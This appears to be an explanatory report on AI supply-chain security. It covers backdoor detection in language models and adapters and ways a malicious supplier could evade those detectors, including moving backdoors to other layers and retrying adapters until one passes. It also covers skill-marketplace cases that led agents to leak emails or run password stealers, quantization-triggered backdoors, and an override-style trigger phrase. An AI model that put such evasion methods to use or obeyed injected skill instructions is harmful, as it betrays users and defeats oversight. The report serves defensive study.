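If the tester knows the trigger, a backdoor is fairly easy to see in a model's activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. A tool that breaks activations down into simpler features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Other researchers used simple formulas on activations to predict when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUC above 0.99, and they did not need the trigger to fit the formulas. But a warning appears only when the trigger is in the input, so before deployment the customer still has to find an input that sets off the backdoor or comes close to doing so.

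Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, try to make coming close enough. Their method is to build an imitation of the suspect model that lacks the backdoor:

1. Choose a public model that is presumably clean.
2. Train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly do not include the trigger.
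3. Run both models on a larger and more varied set of prompts, and measure how far their activations differ on each one.
4. Read the prompts with the largest differences.

One measure of the difference on a prompt $x$ is

$$s(x) = \sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h_l(x), h'_l(x))\big)$$

where $h_l(x)$ and $h'_l(x)$ are the activations of the suspect and the imitation at layer $l$, and the cosine is 1 when the two point in the same direction. The imitation learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour, so $s(x)$ should be small except where the suspect does something that the ordinary prompts never revealed.

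In one test, the suspect model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. On prompts with the trigger, $s(x)$ averaged 204 standard deviations above its mean for harmless prompts. On near misses it was only 3.7 above, but a customer could find this weaker signal without guessing the trigger.

Haselhorst and colleagues then ranked 518 groups of prompts and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 means that the groups most relevant to the backdoor came first. The Harry Potter model scored 0.74 and a reconstruction of a sleeper agent 0.34, while random ordering scored about 0.01. These scores may overstate how well the method works, because the researchers deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. They expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones, but a customer's collection might not. The ranking also produces a top ten for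 clean models, so somebody has to judge whether the results reveal anything.

### A supplier who has read the paper

If a marketplace scans every adapter with the 20-number detector, a malicious supplier who has read the paper describing it can evade it without cryptography. The detector examines the attention matrices of one layer, so the supplier can train those matrices honestly and put the backdoor in the MLP blocks or in another layer. The 20 numbers will then be those of an honest adapter. If the marketplace started examining every matrix, the supplier could spread the backdoor more thinly.

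Lelle's weight test is even easier to evade on Qwen 7B. All the backdoored adapters that Lelle trained from one set of random starting numbers scored below the highest clean adapter. A supplier would only have to start from those numbers. To evade the test of answers, a supplier can choose a trigger unlike anything on the customer's list, as Lelle did with "system override authorized by admin token A7X".

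A supplier who has no such trick can rely on persistence. Imagine a detector that misses 5% of backdoored adapters, and a supplier who trains one after another and publishes the first that passes. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 60 will pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{60} \approx 95\%$$

Checking an adapter's weights with Lelle's method takes less than a second, so the supplier's main cost is training the adapters.

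This is why a benchmark's error rate does not apply to such a supplier. A miss rate of 5% is an average over the backdoored models that the researchers happened to build. It provides almost no information about whether there is a working backdoor that passes the test, or how much effort it takes to find one.

A detector's error rates may not hold in new settings, even when nobody is trying to evade it. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning under the same conditions. Defences designed for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another, and how well a defence worked depended on the model.

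A better experiment gives the attacker access to the detector. Haselhorst and colleagues did this by training the backdoored model with a penalty that pulled its activations towards the public model's on prompts close to the trigger. They report that the penalty could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. This is stronger evidence than a perfect score against attackers who know nothing about the test, but it covers only one way of adapting to the detector. The attacker also did not apply the penalty to the trigger prompts themselves, and a real attacker might find a better compromise between hiding the backdoor and keeping it effective.

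### What a clean verdict is worth

The value of a clean verdict depends on who might have made the backdoor. Let $\pi$ be the share of adapters with a backdoor, $b$ the share of those that the detector passes, and $f$ the share of harmless adapters that it flags. After a clean verdict, the probability of a backdoor is

$$\frac{\pi b}{\pi b + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose that 1% of adapters have a backdoor, and that the detector flags 2% of harmless adapters and misses 5% of backdoored ones ($b = 0.05$). A clean verdict then reduces the probability that an adapter has a backdoor from 1% to about 0.05%. If half of the malicious suppliers know how to evade the detector every time, $b$ rises to 0.525 and the probability after a clean verdict is about 0.54%. If all of them do, a clean verdict leaves the probability at about 1%. Nobody has measured how many malicious suppliers adapt in this way, so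 a customer cannot just take $b$ from a paper.

The benchmark is a better guide when the attacker could not adapt to the detector, provided that it includes similar attacks on a similar base model. An adapter published before anyone described the detector is unlikely to have been designed to evade it. An honest supplier may also have trained on data that somebody else poisoned. In that case, the attacker does not control the training and cannot keep testing finished adapters until one passes.

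If a filter always gives the same answer to the same input, and none of 21 phrases gets a set of attack prompts past it, then those phrases do not work on those prompts, whatever the supplier's intentions or skill. A customer worried about particular inputs, such as phrases that its own systems automatically add to messages, can test exactly those. A test of answers does not rule out a trigger that nobody thought of.

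## Whether the component that runs is the one that was checked

A component is checked at one time and used at a later one. Programmers call these the *time of check* and the *time of use*. If something relevant changes between them, a correct result may no longer apply.

In the classic case, a program with administrator privileges lets users save reports. It checks that Ben may write to the file `report`, then opens `report`. If Ben makes that name refer to the system's password file between the two steps, the program overwrites the password file for him, even though it checked his permission for a different file.

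Let $V(c, e)$ be the verdict on a component $c$ in a setting $e$, which includes everything outside the component that affects what it does. The customer learns $V(c_0, e_0)$ at the time of check but relies on $V(c_1, e_1)$ at the time of use. These verdicts are the same if $c_1 = c_0$ and $e_1 = e_0$. If either has changed, the customer needs another reason to think the change is harmless.

The Linux kernel copies each eBPF program into its own memory before verifying it, so the supplier cannot alter the program during or after the check. By contrast, a marketplace may check a component months before anyone runs it.

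### A page that its makers replaced

In June 2026 the security company AIR published an experiment that exploited this delay. Two of its researchers, Niv Hoffman and Or Nevo, wrote a skill called "brand-landingpage", which interviews users about their brand and designs a web page for them. Hoppe (2026) followed the skill's traces on GitHub in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* and found no harmful command in it. The skill told the agent to set up a Google design tool by following the tool's online documentation, without bothering the user. But the link to the documentation led to a site AIR controlled.

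Constantin (2026), in *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, reports that every scanner AIR tried, including Cisco's and NVIDIA's, marked the skill as safe. AIR then replaced the page with a version that made agents send AIR the user's email address and did nothing else. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the usual signs of a good reputation, such as GitHub stars, gave no warning either.

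AIR, which sells security products, says that the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Whatever the true number, anyone can see from the skill's text that its effect depends on an external page.

Better scanning of the file would not have helped much because, as Hoppe points out, an honest author would write the same instructions for a new tool that changes often. A scanner could flag every skill that follows instructions from a web page, but it would also flag many harmless ones. Scanning the file again later would not have helped either, since the file had not changed. A customer can treat the page as part of the component by saving a copy at review and making the agent use that copy. The customer can also stop the agent from fetching anything else.

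### Skills that turned malicious after gaining users

A month later, an attacker used a similar delay to steal passwords and access keys through skills.sh, a public marketplace for skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces the campaign to a GitHub account that copied the AI tool Paperclip and its skills under a look-alike name.

The marketplace first recorded installations on 5 July, when the skill files were still exact copies of the real ones. On 11 July the attacker added an installation guide with instructions for agents to download and run a program that collected passwords and keys. That day the most popular skill showed 7,800 installations and ranked eighth on the marketplace's trending list. Zenity Labs noticed the campaign on 1 August, and Vercel, which owns the marketplace, removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. The marketplace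 had recorded more than 1.7 million installations of them in total, but it counts installations of each skill separately, so nobody knows how many people the attack affected.

Anyone who checked the skill files between 5 and 10 July would have correctly found them harmless. Even after 11 July, checking only the main file would have missed the attack, because the harmful instruction was in a second document that the agent opened only when it needed to install Paperclip. Some of the skills led the agent to that document only through another skill.

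The same attacker also published two packages on PyPI, the registry for Python code. Researchers found the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, but the skills stayed up for three weeks. One reason may be that PyPI does not let publishers replace a released file, so every change is a new upload that researchers can scan. On skills.sh, the content changed while the name and installation count stayed the same.

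Scanning a marketplace every day, as ClawHub does, shortens the delay but does not affect copies already installed. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that users of the removed skills had to delete their copies themselves.

### A pin that four agents did not enforce

Customers can guard against changed content by *pinning* a component, which means naming the exact version they reviewed. Red Hat (2026) warns that anyone who reinstalls an unpinned Claude Code plugin gets whatever its project contains at that moment. Plugin marketplaces for coding agents can pin a plugin with a commit hash, a 40-character fingerprint that identifies one snapshot of a project.

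A pin works only if the software that installs the plugin enforces it. In May 2026, AIR found that four widely used coding agents (Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI) did not. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agents requested the pinned version but never confirmed that they had received it. Whoever controlled a plugin's project could supply different code, and the agent would still report the reviewed version. AIR called the flaw Plugin4Shell and published it on 17 September. The agents lacked a check, about one line of code, that compares the installed code with the pin and stops if they differ.

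Careful users were exposed too. Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) quotes AIR as saying that the victim "only has to have a plugin installed, from a marketplace they trust". Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so users could receive the replacement without doing anything. The marketplace alone could not prevent this, because the missing check belonged in the agent.

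Someone other than the plugin's original author could also have carried out the attack. AIR says it found 925 skills in active use that somebody had taken over from their maintainers, and that these reached 134,000 agents.

AIR notified all four vendors in June. The table combines AIR's account with what Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) could confirm from the vendors' public pages.

| Agent | Response | Public record |
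|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Release notes do not mention the fix |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0; AIR confirmed this on 12 August | Change log lists the new check |
| GitHub Copilot | No fix by the time AIR published | No sign of a fix found |
| Gemini CLI | Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix it | Google had already announced a replacement |

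GitHub replied that its own site blocks the method. The researchers answered that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites, according to ilsoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*. GitHub's documentation had described pinned plugins as unaffected by later changes to the project.

*An important update* (Lyalin and Mullen, 2026) announced the replacement of Gemini CLI on 19 May, before AIR contacted the vendors, so the dates do not support reports that present the tool's retirement as Google's answer to the flaw. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) quotes Google's promise that organisations with paid licences can keep using Gemini CLI and will continue to get support. Those customers should ask Google whether that support includes a fix.

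AIR also has a commercial interest, since it sells a marketplace that it says was not affected. But OpenAI's change log describes the check that AIR said was missing, which is good evidence that the flaw was real.

### The same file in a new setting

The verdict on a component can fail even if every byte arrives unchanged, because the setting $e$ may be different. For a skill, the setting includes the model that processes it. Zhuang and colleagues found that the same attack may succeed with one model and fail with another. A newer model may refuse an attack that worked on its predecessor, or it may follow an instruction that the older one did not follow. If the customer uses the model through an online service, the provider may be the one that replaces the model.

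A check on one component may not hold once the agent has other components. For example, a policy may forbid an agent to send any message after reading a file. A skill that only reads files satisfies this policy, and so does one that only sends messages, but an agent with both can read a file and then send its contents. The customer has to check the two skills together or have a monitor enforce the policy on the whole agent.

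Models usually change between download and deployment. *Quantisation* stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory. The toy spam filter has weights of 2.1 for "prize" and −1.3 for "meeting", and blocks any message that scores above 1. A message with four "prize"s and six "meeting"s scores

$$4 \times 2.1 - 6 \times 1.3 = 0.6$$

and gets through. If somebody rounds the weights to 2 and −1, the same message scores $8 - 6 = 2$, and the filter blocks it.

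A malicious supplier can exploit differences between the model a customer tests and the one it runs. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024), Kazuki Egashira and colleagues trained language models that behaved well at full precision and badly once a user quantised them with common methods. Many different full-precision weights round to the same value, so the researchers could make the full-precision model look harmless without changing what it would round to. A customer who tested only the downloaded file would not have tested the quantised model it planned to run.

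Combining adapters causes a similar problem. Suppose two adapters for the spam filter each lower the weight for "prize" by 0.6. With either one alone, the weight is 1.5, so the filter still blocks a message that contains "prize" once. With both, the weight is 0.9 and the message gets through. A customer with ten adapters could use them in 1,023 combinations, even if it adds each one only at full strength, and testing each adapter separately covers only ten of those.

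It is therefore best to test a model after the last conversion, in the form that will run. Findings about the original can still help the customer decide whether to convert it.

### What hashes, signatures and build records certify

Several kinds of record help a customer keep $c_1$ equal to $c_0$, or find out where $c_0$ came from. The simplest is a hash. Nobody knows how to find two different files with the same hash under a modern hash function such as SHA-256, so if the hash at loading matches the hash at review, the customer can be practically certain that the bytes are the same.

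Seal, a developer's proposal on samy-blog, applies this to agent plugins. It records the hash of every file when somebody reviews the plugin, and the agent computes the hashes again before each load. Any changed, added or missing file triggers a warning or stops the load. Anyone who reviewed the fake Paperclip skills on 5 July would have got a warning after installing the 11 July version. Seal would not have flagged "brand-landingpage", because only the web page changed.

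A hash is useful only if the customer gets the right one. If an attacker can replace both the file and the hash published beside it, the two will still match. A digital signature on the hash addresses this problem by showing that someone with a particular secret key approved the file. The customer still has to know whose key it is and that nobody has stolen it.

*Model signing* extends this to models, which usually consist of many files. In 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation, working with Google and NVIDIA among others, released a tool that lists the hashes of all of a model's files and signs the list. If an attacker swaps the settings file or the chat template, the signature check fails even though the weights are unchanged. Quantising the model or merging an adapter into it changes the weights, so the supplier's signature no longer matches. An organisation that converts a model has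 to sign the result itself and record which model it started from.

*Build provenance* is a record of how a file was built. It lists the source code, the service that built the file, the steps the service followed and the hash of the result. The best-known standard is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), which began at Google. SLSA's first build level requires the record to exist. The second requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third also requires the service to keep builds from interfering with one another or reaching the signing key.

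The second PyPI package in the Paperclip campaign had harmless public source code. But the automated process that published the package downloaded a finished file containing a password stealer, which the attacker had uploaded by hand, and sent it to PyPI instead of building the package from that source. A provenance record could truthfully have named the harmless project and the process that published the file. To notice the problem, a customer would have had to read the build steps as well as the source.

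A *component inventory*, or software bill of materials, lists what a product contains, and newer versions also cover models and datasets. An inventory is most useful after someone finds a problem. When Vercel removed the fake Paperclip skills, a company with an up-to-date inventory could have looked up which machines still had them.

| Record | What it certifies | A harmful component that would pass |
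|---|---|---|
| Hash | These are the bytes that somebody reviewed | A skill that relies on a page its maker later replaces |
| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved these bytes | Malware from a dishonest signer, or from a thief with the key |
| Build provenance | A certain service made this file by certain steps | A program built correctly from malicious source code |
| Inventory | The supplier says that these parts are inside | A model with a backdoor, correctly listed |

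All four records cover a component's identity and origin, not its behaviour. If a model had a backdoor when its developer signed it, the signature helps ensure that the backdoor reaches the customer intact. The customer therefore needs a separate reason to think the original was safe. Once it has checked the original carefully, the records let it apply the result to every later copy.

### Clean source and a dirty compiler

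Provenance seems to offer a shortcut. If a record proves that a program came from certain source code, the customer could read the source and ignore the machine code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, explained in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why this can fail. He described a compiler altered in two ways:

1. When it compiles the program that checks users' passwords, it adds a second password that only the attacker knows.
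2. When it compiles the compiler's own source code, it adds both alterations to the result.

The attacker uses the altered compiler once, then restores the original source. The source code of the password program and the compiler is now clean. But anyone who rebuilds the compiler uses the existing one, which adds the alterations again. Nobody can find them by reading source code.

A truthful provenance record would not reveal the attack, because the altered compiler really did build the program from clean source. The remedy is to bring in a second compiler. David A. Wheeler developed this idea into *diverse double-compiling*, and his 2009 dissertation contains a proof that it works and a test on GCC, a widely used compiler. Let $A$ be the suspect compiler, $s$ its source code and $T$ a compiler from somebody else:

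1. Compile $s$ with $T$ to get a new compiler, $X_1 = T(s)$.
2. Compile $s$ again with that new compiler to get $X_2 = X_1(s)$.
3. Compare $X_2$ with $A$, byte by byte.

$X_1$ will usually differ from $A$, because $T$ generates different machine instructions. But if neither $T$ nor $A$ has been tampered with, $X_1$ and $A$ both behave as $s$ describes, so they produce the same output when they compile $s$. If $A$ also came from compiling $s$ with itself, that output is $A$, so $X_2 = A$. If $A$ contains Thompson's alterations but $T$ has not been tampered with, $X_2$ will not contain them.

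The method requires that the same compiler and source always produce the same bytes. $T$ does not have to be trustworthy in every respect, but it must not add the same alterations. A match shows only that $A$ corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to read $s$ to learn whether it is harmless.

### What a rebuild would mean for weights

A model's closest equivalent to source code is its training data, the training program and the random numbers used in training. Rebuilding the model means training it again. Few customers could afford to do this for a large language model, and most suppliers do not publish the data.

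Even a customer with the money and data to retrain the model would have trouble comparing the result with the supplied weights. Rounding differs slightly from one processor to another, and training involves so many calculations that these differences can grow. Developers can make training repeatable by fixing the hardware, the software and the order of operations, but this usually slows it down. If the two sets of weights are not identical, the customer has to decide whether the difference is harmless, which is again the problem of detecting backdoors.

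An exact match would also mean less than it does for a compiler, because nobody can read billions of pages of training data as a programmer reads source code. In Lelle's experiment, 25 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in an adapter. Anyone who repeated that training with the same data would get the same backdoor, and a cryptographic proof that the training was done correctly would not rule it out either.

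Developers often train new models on text that older models wrote, so a model can pass on a hidden trait much as Thompson's compiler passed on its backdoor. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although the lists never mentioned owls. This happened only when both models started from the same or closely matched weights. Reading the training data would not have revealed the preference, but generating the data with an unrelated model would have avoided it, much as using an independent compiler avoids the backdoor.

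Rebuilding is more practical for steps after training, such as quantising a model or merging an adapter, because they take far less computation and the customer can often make them exactly repeatable. If a stranger offers a quantised copy of a well-known model, the customer can download the original from its developer, run the same conversion program with the same settings, and compare hashes. An even simpler option is to convert the original and use that copy instead of the stranger's. Either way, the customer can confirm that the conversion was honest, but still has to test how the converted model behaves.

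### What EU law asks about pre-trained components

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires some protection against tampered models in high-risk AI systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness. The duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops such a system or has it developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. A bank that fine-tunes a downloaded model to approve its customers' loans would normally be a provider, but a programmer who installs a plugin in a coding agent normally would not.

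The Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout their life cycle. Where appropriate, the provider's technical measures must also prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on "pre-trained components used in training", which the Act calls *model poisoning*. The Act does not prescribe a test or require proof that a component has no backdoor. The original developer's signature could help the bank show that nobody altered the model in transit, but it would not help with a backdoor that was there from the start.

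These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.
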